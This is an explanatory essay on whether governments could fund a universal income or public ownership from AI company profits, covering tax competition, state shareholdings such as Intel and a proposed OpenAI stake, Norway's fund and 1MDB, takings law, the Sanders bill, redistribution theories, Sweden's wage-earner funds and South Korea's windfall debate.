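Suppose a data centre earns 10% a year before tax. A country that taxes capital income at 40% leaves the owner with 6%, while a neighbour that charges 15% leaves her with 8.5%, so she would rather build the next one there.

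Existing data centres are hard to move, but companies can easily shift the profits abroad. A company might sell €100 million of AI services in France and pay €90 million in licence fees to a sister company that owns the model in a low-tax country. That would leave €10 million, minus other costs, for France to tax. France could tax the licence fees as they left the country, or calculate the company's taxable profit from France's share of its worldwide sales. Nayebi discusses both approaches, and they could help countries that buy most of their AI from abroad.

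Competition between governments can reduce revenue even if no company moves. Suppose two countries each have $100 billion of capital income and tax it at 30%, raising $30 billion apiece. If one cut its rate to 20%, it could attract all the capital and raise $40 billion, leaving the other with nothing. The other therefore cuts its rate too. The capital stays evenly divided, but each country now raises only $20 billion. Both would have raised more by agreeing to keep the 30% rate.

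More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. But in January 2026, negotiators exempted groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border rules. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so the exemption covers many of the companies whose taxes would matter most to a guarantee funded by AI.

Growiec and colleagues describe a stricter plan by Larsen and others, in which countries would jointly limit the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and use the revenue to pay a citizen's dividend. Companies would have to buy permits before building anything, so they would have fewer chances to hide profits later. But the plan would need much closer cooperation than a minimum tax, because a country outside the agreement could offer to host the factories.

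Capital is less mobile than these examples imply when a location has cheap electricity, skilled workers or customers who need machines nearby. For example, a robot that cleans flats in Paris has to be in Paris. The United States, which has many of the leading developers and data centres, could probably raise its taxes further than a small country before much investment left.

### What a country could afford

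The United States could afford a $12,000 UBI for every adult today, but not from AI income. Taxes would have to rise from about 25% of GDP to about 36%, slightly above the OECD average. Other rich countries collect that much, though they spend most of it on pensions and services. AI shares could currently add about $1,000 per person if the whole Sanders bill passed and the market could absorb the sales. That would help many households but not guarantee their basic needs. Targeted support for the poorest would be a better use of the money until AI profits are much larger.

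Partial automation might fund payments of a few thousand dollars a year. A transfer of 5% of GDP would give each American adult about $5,500 at today's level of output. If costs took 60% of what automated capital earned and the government captured one-third of the rest, that capital would have to earn 38% of GDP to pay for the transfer. If Growiec and colleagues are right that AI's share of income eventually fades, the government would have to replace this revenue with broader taxes. However, most people would still have wages, so fewer would need a full income from the state.

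Under full automation, the government would have to replace nearly all wages as well as the taxes on them. US output is roughly $90,000 per person. If the country reinvests a fifth of that, $72,000 is left, and a government that captures a third of the remainder gets $24,000. Tax-funded public spending already costs about $22,500 per person, which would leave only $1,500 for a new payment. The government could free up more by replacing existing pensions and benefits, but full automation without growth would not make a generous guarantee affordable.

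If output triples, the same government collects $72,000 per person. It could pay everyone $49,500 if public services cost no more than they do now, but only $4,500 if their cost tripled too. Even a government that collected 15% of output could pay $9,900 if the cost of services didn't rise. Large payments therefore depend mainly on output growing much faster than the cost of public services. That is plausible if machines can also nurse patients and look after children, but much less so if AI mainly makes software and office work cheap.

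## Whether governments can own AI companies and run them well

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when those companies earn more. It also decides which models they may release, whether they may merge and where they may build data centres.

### A regulator with a stake

When an American AI company makes $100 of taxable profit, the federal government takes $21 in tax. If the government also owned half the shares, its half of the remaining $79 would bring its total to $60.50. A safety rule that cost the company $100 would then cost the government $60.50 instead of $21. With the 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed, the government's total would be only about $25, so a stake that size raises more worry about favours than about money.

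That offer became public in early July 2026, six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman had also raised the idea of a stake with Lutnick and other officials. He had first suggested it long before the government's review, so the timing does not prove that the two sides struck a bargain. But as Axios pointed out, a shareholding would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about OpenAI's models.

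The government already has this problem with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of awarded but unpaid subsidies into a 9.9% stake. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the legal liability of company directors, notes that the government may be Intel's regulator, funder, customer and shareholder at once. Avi-Yonah reports that two former officials who ran the subsidy programme asked whether policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

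Other deals also give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates. *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) describes an agreement in which the government would take 10% of the exploration company Trilogy Metals and approve a road the company needed to reach its mining claims in Alaska. The government can have a conflict of interest even without owning shares. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences, so the government now earns money from exports that it restricts for security reasons.

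Quartz reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren fears a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would be lenient about safety while the company was doing well and rescue it if it got into trouble.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook what public shareholding could do for democracy. They ask whether the public will have any real say in how a few AI companies change work and public debate, and they point to Volkswagen and Renault, where public shareholders have helped limit the movement of jobs abroad. Board seats could also help with safety, because regulators often see a product when it is nearly finished and a director can ask about the testing budget a year earlier.

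Volkswagen's record supports both sides. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on the supervisory board. This has helped protect German factories. But it did not stop Volkswagen from installing software in millions of diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. American regulators, which had no stake in the company, made the cheating public in 2015. One company's record cannot settle the question, but a public shareholder seems more likely to protect people it hears from often, such as workers, than other people harmed by the company's pollution.

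The usual remedy is to have one agency hold the shares and another write the safety rules. This would help, although in the United States both would probably answer to the same president.

### Norway's fund and Malaysia's 1MDB

Norway's oil fund manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate, and a unit of the central bank chooses the investments. The mandate is to earn the highest return possible at an acceptable risk. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. Under a spending rule, the government should withdraw no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation, currently 3% a year. An ethics council recommends which companies to exclude, such as tobacco producers, and the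 central bank decides.

Malaysia's 1MDB, a state fund set up in 2009, had few of these protections. Prime Minister Najib Razak was also finance minister and chaired 1MDB's board of advisers, and the fund's rules required his written approval for important decisions. The US Justice Department calculated that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion. Some of it paid for paintings, a yacht and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. In 2015 Najib removed the attorney general, who was investigating the fund. Najib lost the election three years later, and Malaysian courts have since convicted him twice.

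| | Norway's fund | 1MDB | Fund in the Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of assets | Oil revenue | Mostly borrowing | New shares from AI companies |
| Who decides | Central bank managers | Prime minister | Seven commissioners |
| Goal | Return at acceptable risk | Vaguely defined development | Five goals in no order |
| Holdings | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies | Energy companies, land and obscure overseas funds | Half of each large American AI company |
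| Openness | Publishes its holdings and votes | Late accounts and repeated changes of auditor | Would publish its votes every quarter |

Good rules only partly explain Norway's success, because the country already had honest courts and a free press before it found oil. Canada's public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion, is another success, and the Hoover Institution praises it. An independent process selects the fund's directors for their expertise, and the directors, not politicians, appoint its managers. Changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

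Even Norway has relaxed its fund's rules under pressure. In November 2025 its parliament suspended ethical exclusions while it reviewed the guidelines, partly because the government feared that the guidelines could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

The bigger difficulty in copying Norway is that an AI fund would own large stakes in companies at home. Suppose an AI company plans to close a data centre in Ohio. Norway's fund might own 1.5% of the company, too little to prevent the closure, and no Norwegian politician would lose votes over it. An American fund with half the shares could prevent it, and Ohio's senators would demand that it did. People would also blame the fund if it stayed out of the dispute.

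Norway can also sell its shares in a badly run company without much effect on the price. A fund that owned half of Nvidia would drive the price down long before it finished selling, so it would have to try to improve the management instead.

Supporters of large stakes can reply that Norway's government also holds them outside its oil fund, including about two thirds of the energy company Equinor and more than half of the telecoms company Telenor. It expects a commercial return from both, keeps ministers and civil servants off their boards and acts through shareholders' meetings. So a government can own much of a large domestic company without running it badly, but it has to accept limits on its own power. Senator Sanders may be unwilling to accept those limits, because he wants the shares largely for the power they give.

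### When cutting costs harms quality

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company to provide it. Their main example is prisons.

Suppose a prison manager can save $1 million by hiring less experienced guards, but the resulting violence would cost prisoners and the public $1.5 million. The contract does not specify how experienced the guards must be. A private contractor hires the less experienced guards because it keeps the $1 million and does not pay for the violence. A public manager needs the government's permission, and the government refuses because the harm exceeds the saving.

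Suppose either manager could design a training programme worth $1 million to the public, but would need at least $300,000 to make the effort worthwhile. The contractor can bargain with the government for half the benefit, or $500,000, so it designs the programme. The public manager has less bargaining power, because the government could replace him and still use part of his idea. If he can expect only $250,000, he won't design it.

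If *c* is the saving from a cost cut, *b* the harm to quality and *v* the value of an improvement, the gains before the cost of effort are:

| Who gains | Gain |
|---|---|
| Society | *c* − *b* + *v* |
| Private contractor | *c* + *v*/2 |
| Public manager | (*m*/2) × (*c* − *b* + *v*) |

Here *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government would lose without this manager. The contractor ignores *b*, so it cuts too much. The public manager takes *b* into account but receives only a fraction of every gain, so he does too little of everything. Public ownership is better when innovation matters little and cost cuts can do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent. Private ownership is better when innovation matters a lot, or when competition and contracts can protect quality.

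A company could save money by testing a medical model on fewer kinds of patient, and a hospital might not notice. That is a reason for public ownership. But AI improves so quickly that a publicly owned developer with weak incentives to innovate could fall far behind. Together, these points seem to favour private companies developing models and public bodies running some of the services that use them, such as care homes, where residents often cannot complain or leave.

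Hart, Shleifer and Vishny mostly assume that the government wants what is best for society. The case for public provision becomes stronger if politicians take bribes from contractors, and weaker if they give public jobs to their supporters.

Comparisons of actual companies mostly favour private ownership. In a 2020 study of roughly a million firms in 109 countries, the International Monetary Fund found that state-owned firms were on average about a third less productive than private ones. The gap was smaller where corruption was low. Part of the gap may exist because governments take over failing companies, or tell the firms they own to keep prices low and staff employed. During the financial crisis, for example, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of roughly 60%, and lost about $10 billion when it sold, according to Fortune (2025). It invested to prevent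 a collapse, and a private investor looking for profit would probably have stayed away.

Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining's 1989 study of the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States is more worrying for the Sanders bill. The bill would give every large American AI company both state and private owners, and the study found that such companies performed substantially worse than private ones. They were also no more profitable than fully state-owned companies, and sometimes less so. Boardman and Vining suggest that conflict between the two kinds of owner may be to blame.

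Competition can matter more than ownership. Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen (1980) compared Canada's two big railways, one public and one private, which competed for the same customers. By the end of the period they studied, the public railway was at least as productive as the private one. This is encouraging for a public AI model that competes with private ones, but less so for a fund that would own half of every competitor.

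Intel's share price is weak evidence about the government as an owner. Rami and Griffin write that the shares rose more than 300% in the year after the first reports of a government stake, but demand for AI chips lifted the whole industry, and the government agreed not to run the company. By late August the shares had also fallen 37% from their June peak.

### Tax or confiscation

The US Constitution allows Congress to tax, but the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without "just compensation". If a court treated the Sanders bill's transfer of shares as a taking, the government would owe the shareholders roughly what the shares were worth. Sanders values the shares at about $7 trillion, so the fund would begin with a debt as large as its assets.

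The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that calling the transfer a tax makes no difference. Otherwise, he writes, the government could take over your house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. He cites a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court found a taking even though New York had only required a landlord to accept a cable company's equipment on her roof. Somin thinks the bill's aim of gaining control over the companies confirms that it is more than a tax.

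Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the 1929 ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court has also said repeatedly that ordinary taxes are not takings, even when they are high. But Maryland took only 10% of the shells, and shells, unlike shares, carry no voting rights. A closer precedent may be a 2015 case about raisins. To support prices, a federal programme had made growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year, and the Court ruled that this was a taking. Supporters of the bill could answer that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that newly issued shares never belonged to the existing shareholders. The shareholders would reply that they had still lost half the value of their investment.

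A second constitutional problem is that a court could decide the levy is a tax on property rather than on doing business. Congress would then have to divide it among the states by population. Mississippi would owe as much per resident as California despite having far fewer AI companies, which would make the tax unworkable. The bill calls the levy an "excise tax" on AI activity, probably to avoid this. In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a similar description of a federal tax on corporations, but that tax took 1% of their income rather than half their shares.

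The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders may challenge the bill if it becomes law. The outcome is uncertain, but a smaller levy that let companies choose to pay in cash would be easier to defend as a tax.

Negotiated stakes can also be challenged in court. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in March 2026 to undo the government's investment, arguing that the semiconductor law allows the government to give grants but not to demand shares in return. Lutnick says that federal law authorised the deal, and he and Intel's directors have asked the court to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Lutnick moved the case from Delaware state court to federal court in April. If Paisner wins, other stakes that the government took under the same law would be in doubt.

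### Customers abroad

For years the United States urged its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their phone networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy. Quartz suggests that a large U.S. government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would raise the same concern about the United States. A German hospital, for example, might hesitate to send patient records to a company with directors chosen by Washington.

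Intel, which earned 76% of its revenue outside the United States in its 2024 financial year, warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws, according to PYMNTS.

But the US government can already interfere with American AI companies without owning any of them. Tom's Hardware reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for most of June 2026. Since then, careful foreign customers have had reason to worry regardless of who owns the company. Customers also buy aircraft from Airbus even though France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of it, but the comparison is limited because AI models process customers' documents and aircraft don't. An AI company would probably lose few customers if the government held a small stake without board seats, but it could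 lose many if the government held half the votes.

### The commission in the Sanders bill

The proposed Independent Commission for Democratic AI has good protections against theft. Its members would face limits on their shareholdings and later jobs, and nobody who had worked for an AI company in the previous two years could join. The fund would receive its shares directly instead of borrowing money to invest, as 1MDB did with much of the money that passed through it.

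The commission has weaker protections against political interference than the Federal Reserve, to which Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it. Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times. The commissioners' terms are much shorter and the bill does not stagger them, so one president could choose all seven at the start. The lists of candidates would offer little protection if one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, because that party's leaders would write them. The party could fill four seats with its members and the other three with sympathetic independents.

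The rule that a president can remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect may not survive. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of two independent labour agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court, and suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case.

The commission's goals would make its performance hard to judge. Suppose an AI company wants to replace 5,000 of its own staff with software. A director could lawfully oppose this for the sake of worker welfare or support it for the sake of financial solvency, and the bill would protect the director from being sued over either choice. The Norwegian fund is easier to judge because anyone can compare its return with the market's.

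Finding capable staff could be difficult too. The U.S. Senate bill caps their pay at a federal rate of about $185,000 a year, far below what AI companies and large investment funds offer experienced people. South Korea has struggled to hire public AI specialists on civil service pay, which suggests that the cap would make hiring harder.

The bill is also meant to rule out bailouts, but it only stops the fund's own money from going to failing companies. Congress could still rescue them with other money, and it would be under great pressure to do so if every voter received a payment that depended on the companies' share prices.

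### Shares without votes

Many of these problems come from the fund's voting rights. If the fund held non-voting shares, senators could not use it to save a data centre, government directors could not coordinate rival companies, and foreign customers would have less to fear. The transfer might also look more like a tax, since the government would gain money but not control.

The United States already does something similar. The retirement plan for federal employees invests hundreds of billions of dollars in shares. The law forbids the officials who run the plan from voting those shares, and private fund managers vote them instead.

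The US government's stake in Intel is an example to avoid because its votes favor the current directors. Lutnick said before the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares, but Intel says the government received ordinary shares and promised to vote them with the board, with limited exceptions. If the government always supports the board with its 9.9% of the votes, shareholders who want to replace the directors need more than 55% of the remaining votes. Non-voting shares would leave the decision to the other shareholders.

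If the fund gave up its votes, it could not make a company pay dividends, and the remaining owners might pay themselves in ways that excluded the public, such as generous salaries. The law would have to guarantee the fund the same payments per share as private owners and let it sue if they cheated. The public would also lose its say on safety as a shareholder and would have to rely on a regulator instead. Giving up votes still seems reasonable if the fund's main purpose is to pay for food and housing, because safety rules can apply to every company, including those too small for the fund to own.

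A government that held only non-voting shares would still have a financial conflict of interest, because it would lose money whenever a rule lowered AI profits. Norway reduced its dependence on oil by investing oil revenue in shares of thousands of other companies, and an American fund could gradually reduce its dependence on AI by selling AI shares and buying a worldwide portfolio. But the public would then gain less if AI companies ended up with most of the economy's income, which is when people would need the fund most.

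## Which political systems would adopt public ownership or a universal income

No country unconditionally pays all its residents enough to live on, and none has taken half an industry's shares through a tax. Predictions about which countries might do either have to rely on general theories of redistribution and on the few governments that have tried something similar.

### Three theories of redistribution

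In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard start from the fact that most people earn less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull it up. Suppose the average income is $60,000 but the median voter, who has half the population above her and half below, earns $45,000. If the government taxes everyone at the same rate and shares the money equally, she gets back more than she pays. She still doesn't want a 100% tax, because people would earn less, leaving less to share.

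In a simple version of the model, a tax at rate *t* raises *t* − *ct*²/2 of the average income per person, where *c* measures how much the tax discourages earning. The median voter's preferred rate is then

*t* = (1 − median income / average income) / *c*.

If *c* is 1, she wants a tax rate of 25%, at which she pays $11,250 and receives about $13,100. If AI then raises average income to $90,000 by enriching owners while her income stays the same, she wants a rate of 50%. The model therefore predicts that democracies will redistribute much more as AI profits grow.

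Real democracies do not follow this pattern closely. The gap between average and median incomes is wider in the United States than in Sweden, yet Sweden redistributes more. Poorer people vote less often, and many vote on issues other than money. The model also assumes that politicians give the median voter what she wants. It does not predict whether a government will tax companies or own them.

Power resources theory, which the sociologists Walter Korpi and Gøsta Esping-Andersen developed in the 1980s, explains the difference between Sweden and the United States better. It holds that workers, who have less money than owners but outnumber them, gain power by organising, and that large welfare states are built where unions and their allied left-wing parties are strong. About two thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union, compared with one in ten Americans. If AI replaces most workers, the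 theory implies that they will find it harder to win such benefits, because a strike does little harm to an employer who no longer needs the strikers.

Selectorate theory deals with dictatorships as well as democracies. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to keep his supporters loyal, and can either pay them cash or build a water system worth $200 to every resident. If he needs only 1,000 generals and businessmen, he can pay each of them $1 million, so he chooses cash. If he needs ten million voters, the cash comes to only $100 each, so he builds the water system.

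Each extra recipient of a universal income adds to its cost, so it is not quite like a water system. A party that needs the votes of half the electorate can pay everyone $1,000 or, for the same total, pay its own half $2,000. Selectorate theory therefore gives more reason to expect good public services in a democracy than to expect a universal income. It also predicts that parties will aim cash at groups that vote for them, such as pensioners.

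### Sweden's wage-earner funds

If power resources theory is right, a levy on shares should have been easiest to introduce in 1970s Sweden, where most workers belonged to a union and the Social Democrats had led nearly every government since 1932.

The idea came from the success of the blue-collar union confederation, LO, in bargaining for equal pay for the same job in every company. The most profitable companies could have paid more, but their owners kept the difference. LO asked one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner, to find a remedy. His plan, which LO adopted in 1976, required larger companies to issue new shares every year worth 20% of their profits and give them to funds run by the unions.

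The funds would have taken control slowly. If a company earns a return *r* on its shareholders' capital, its fund owns half of it after about

ln 2 / ln(1 + 0.2*r*) years,

which is 35 years at a 10% return and 18 years at 20%. The Sanders bill would transfer half at once. Workers would not have received any shares or cash in their own names, because Meidner wanted to change who held power in companies, and people with individual accounts could have cashed in.

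The Social Democrats lost the election that September, though a dispute over nuclear power probably hurt them too. They returned to office in 1982 and passed a much weaker law the next year.

| | Meidner's plan, 1976 | The law of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | New shares worth 20% of yearly profits | A 20% tax on profits above a threshold, and a small payroll charge |
| How the funds got shares | Directly from the companies | By buying them on the stock market |
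| Limit on ownership | None | 8% of the votes in a listed company for each of five funds |
| Who ran the funds | Unions | Boards appointed by the government, with a majority for employees |
| End date | None | No new money after 1990 |

Even this version met fierce resistance. In October 1983, tens of thousands of people, many of them business owners, marched through Stockholm against the funds. During the parliamentary debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude poem about the policy he was there to defend. A centre-right government abolished the funds in 1992 and put much of the money into research foundations. The Social Democrats won the next election but did not bring the funds back.

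The plan gave its opponents much stronger reasons to fight than it gave its supporters. A factory owner stood to lose control of her company, while a worker there would have seen no change in her pay. White-collar unions, whose members voted for several parties, did not campaign for the funds. Voters could also reasonably doubt that moving power from a few rich families to a few union officials would help them.

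The economy may have mattered as much as the design. By the early 1980s Sweden had high inflation and weak investment, and Social Democratic ministers wanted companies to earn more. Korpi could also reply that business has its own power resources and used them. The case is still awkward for his theory, because few labour movements will ever be as strong as Sweden's was.

Sweden's public pension funds, which also own shares, survived. People expect a pension from them, so a politician who abolished them would take something from nearly everyone. The Sanders bill may partly reflect this lesson, since its sponsor promises each American a payment. But its commission would hold the kind of power over companies that helped defeat Meidner's plan.

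### South Korea's citizen dividend

South Korea has a visible windfall from AI because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips for AI data centres. The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026) reported that the two companies' combined operating profit would probably exceed 600 trillion won this year, up from about 90 trillion. In May, Financial News (2026) cited one forecast that their corporate tax alone could reach 120 trillion won.

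On 11 May, South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed on Facebook that the country return part of the gains from AI to all citizens, arguing that the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base behind them. English-language media called this a citizen dividend, but according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026), Kim wrote of a "national dividend" and did not commit to a cash payment. The money could support young entrepreneurs, pensions, artists, a basic income in rural areas or accounts for retraining. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* connects the idea to President Lee Jae-myung's "basic society", which aims to ensure a minimum standard of living for all South Koreans.

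The next morning the KOSPI, the country's main share index, came within a point of 8,000 for the first time. It then fell to 5.1% below the previous day's close and recovered to finish about 2% down. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) blamed confusion over Kim's post for the swings. But Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* points out that Kim had posted the night before, and that the market rose at the opening and began to fall only at around 10 a.m. Investors may have been reacting to news reports about the post. The partial recovery after Kim clarified his meaning suggests that the post had some effect.

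People were confused about whether Kim wanted to share companies' excess profit or the government's excess tax revenue. Herald Business notes that he used the two terms interchangeably in a post of more than 7,000 characters. A levy on excess profit would take more from Samsung, while excess tax revenue comes from taxes Samsung would have to pay anyway. After the market fell, Kim said he meant the tax revenue.

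Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reports that the president's office called the post a personal opinion unrelated to any internal discussion. On 13 May, Lee accused some media of spreading fake news and wrote that Kim had said the government was reviewing a plan to distribute excess tax revenue to citizens, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). The two statements appear to contradict each other. Bloomberg later corrected its first report.

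Park Su-young, a legislator from the conservative People Power Party, called the idea "socialist-style distribution" and asked how companies would pay for future investment if their profits went to unions and the public. That objection applies to a new levy, but not to sharing tax revenue that the companies already owe. His warning that nobody knew when the chip boom would end was stronger, because a permanent dividend would need another source of money after the boom.

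Samsung's unions also used their bargaining power to claim part of the windfall for their members, threatening to strike for larger bonuses. Power resources theory predicts that organised workers will push for a bigger welfare state instead. A ruling-party legislator argued that farmers deserved a share because they had borne the cost of the free trade agreements that opened markets for chips.

Ministers also disagreed. *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* (Jo, 2026) reports that the finance minister wanted to save part of the money in a sovereign wealth fund. The labour minister called semiconductors a "public good" and proposed talks on sharing the gains more widely among workers, while the industry minister wanted the companies to reinvest their profits. Jo also notes that a former prime minister proposed in 2011 that large companies share excess profits with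 their suppliers. Business groups resisted, and the plan shrank to voluntary agreements.

The government settled on a "Future Fund" for long-term investment. The National Assembly passed the law creating it on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to Edaily's Korean-language report on the vote (2026). The fund should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, or about $151 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The People Power Party, which had wanted to repay government debt instead, won two concessions in the final deal, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The government may change only 20% of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, down from 30% in the original bill, and it can use surplus money to redeem bonds.

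The fund will support young people, new industries, regional development and education, but its listed uses do not include a payment to every citizen (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). If the government divided the starting capital equally among the country's 52 million residents, each would receive a single payment of about 3.9 million won ($2,900).

About 39 trillion won of the fund's capital is excess tax revenue, the money Kim had wanted to return to citizens. The budget ministry defines this as revenue above its own forecast, which would be a poor basis for a dividend because its size depends on the forecast. If the ministry collects 450 trillion won, the excess is 50 trillion if it had forecast 400 trillion, but only 10 trillion if it had forecast 440 trillion. Most of the rest is "windfall revenue", which the ministry measures against a long-term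 trend.

A separate sovereign wealth fund is less certain. *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) describes a plan to put 20 trillion won of assets into a new account at the Korea Investment Corporation, which now invests only abroad. The account would buy and vote shares in Korean AI, chip and robotics companies. South Korea already collects some inheritance and gift taxes in shares, and about 4 trillion won of the account's capital would be shares that families handed over this way.

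A ruling-party legislator introduced the necessary bill in October (Lee and Seo, 2026, in Korean). Critics at a parliamentary audit said the fund would have only about 1 trillion won a year to invest, because much of its capital is in shares that are hard to sell (Edaily's report on the audit, 2026, in Korean). In late November, Edaily described the bill's passage this year as uncertain (report on the bill's prospects, 2026, in Korean).

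Within seven months of Kim's post, South Korea had put a large windfall into public investment rather than a universal payment. Selectorate theory is one explanation, since spending on young people and poorer regions lets a government choose who benefits. Caution about a boom that may not last explains the decision equally well.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans seem to favour public ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. 69% were in favour, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). Support was 64% when Verasight mentioned that Senator Sanders backed it, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

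Verasight (2026) found that 48% of Republicans supported the proposal even when they knew it was Sanders's. Support was highest, at 81%, among people aged 18 to 29, and it barely varied with income or education. The small difference by income is odd if people support redistribution because they expect to gain from it, as Meltzer and Richard assume. Perhaps most respondents thought they had little AI stock to lose, whatever they earned.

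Universal income is less popular than help with finding work. Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund various programmes. Job training for displaced workers and a job creation programme each got 74% support, more generous unemployment insurance got 70%, and a universal basic income got 59%.

That is still higher than earlier support for a UBI with no mention of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* found that in 2020, 45% of Americans favoured a government payment of about $1,000 a month to every adult citizen and 54% opposed it. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the gap does not measure a change in opinion. It is consistent with the idea that people accept a UBI more readily when someone else seems to be paying.

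Bharat Ramamurti, who advised President Biden on economic policy, reports a similar preference for work in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. People preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income as a response to unemployment. In a survey he discusses, the most common answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share. He found only a modest gap between the parties, and even Trump voters preferred sharing AI profits widely to keeping them private.

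These answers come from people who have heard little argument about the policy. Verasight began its survey on the day Sanders introduced his bill, before anyone could campaign against it. A retired teacher, for example, might approve of a levy on AI companies and then learn from an advertisement that her pension fund owns shares in them.

### What could pass in Washington

Once S. 4825 lapses in January, Sanders will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A tax can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions that are not mainly about the budget, so the levy might qualify but the commission and its board seats might not. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

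Trump is not opposed to public shareholding in general, as his administration's talks with OpenAI show. Fortune (2026) found interest in the idea among his supporters and progressive Democrats. A small voluntary stake like the one OpenAI has discussed therefore looks much more likely to pass than a levy.

AI investors are also better organised than the people who would receive the payments. In 2025, a political committee called Leading the Future raised about $125 million, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It supports candidates who want light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger AI safeguards.

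Both groups were set up to fight over regulation rather than ownership, so their spending isn't evidence of a campaign against S. 4825. It does show how little the companies would need to spend compared with what they could lose, since Leading the Future's $125 million is less than 0.002% of the $7 trillion in shares that Sanders wants to transfer. An American who might gain $1,030 a year from the bill has much less reason to spend weeks campaigning for it than the companies have to oppose it.

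Political scientists disagree about how often the rich prevail over popular opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on government policy once they accounted for what affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted. But rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing. In a later study of similar data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that when the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. A levy on shares would be an extreme case, since few policies have threatened rich people with so large a loss.

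### Votes on basic income

People have usually been more cautious when voting than when answering polls. In June 2016, 76.9% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to introduce a basic income. The amendment did not specify an amount, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and a quarter of that for each child. The government estimated the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year and warned that taxes would have to rise.

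The campaigners' plan would have given most Swiss workers little extra money. Someone earning 6,000 francs a month would have received 2,500 francs from the state, and a levy would have taken the same amount out of her wages. Mainly people with low or no earnings would have gained. A typical worker who voted only on the basis of her own income had no reason to support the plan and some reason to worry about taxes. The result therefore doesn't clearly contradict Meltzer and Richard, even though most Swiss people earn less than the average.

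In October 2025, about 63% of voters in Hamburg rejected a basic income experiment proposed by campaigners. The city would have paid 2,000 people a basic income for three years and studied the results, at a cost of roughly €50 million. On the same day, a majority approved a stricter climate law, so voters were not simply hostile to expensive new policies.

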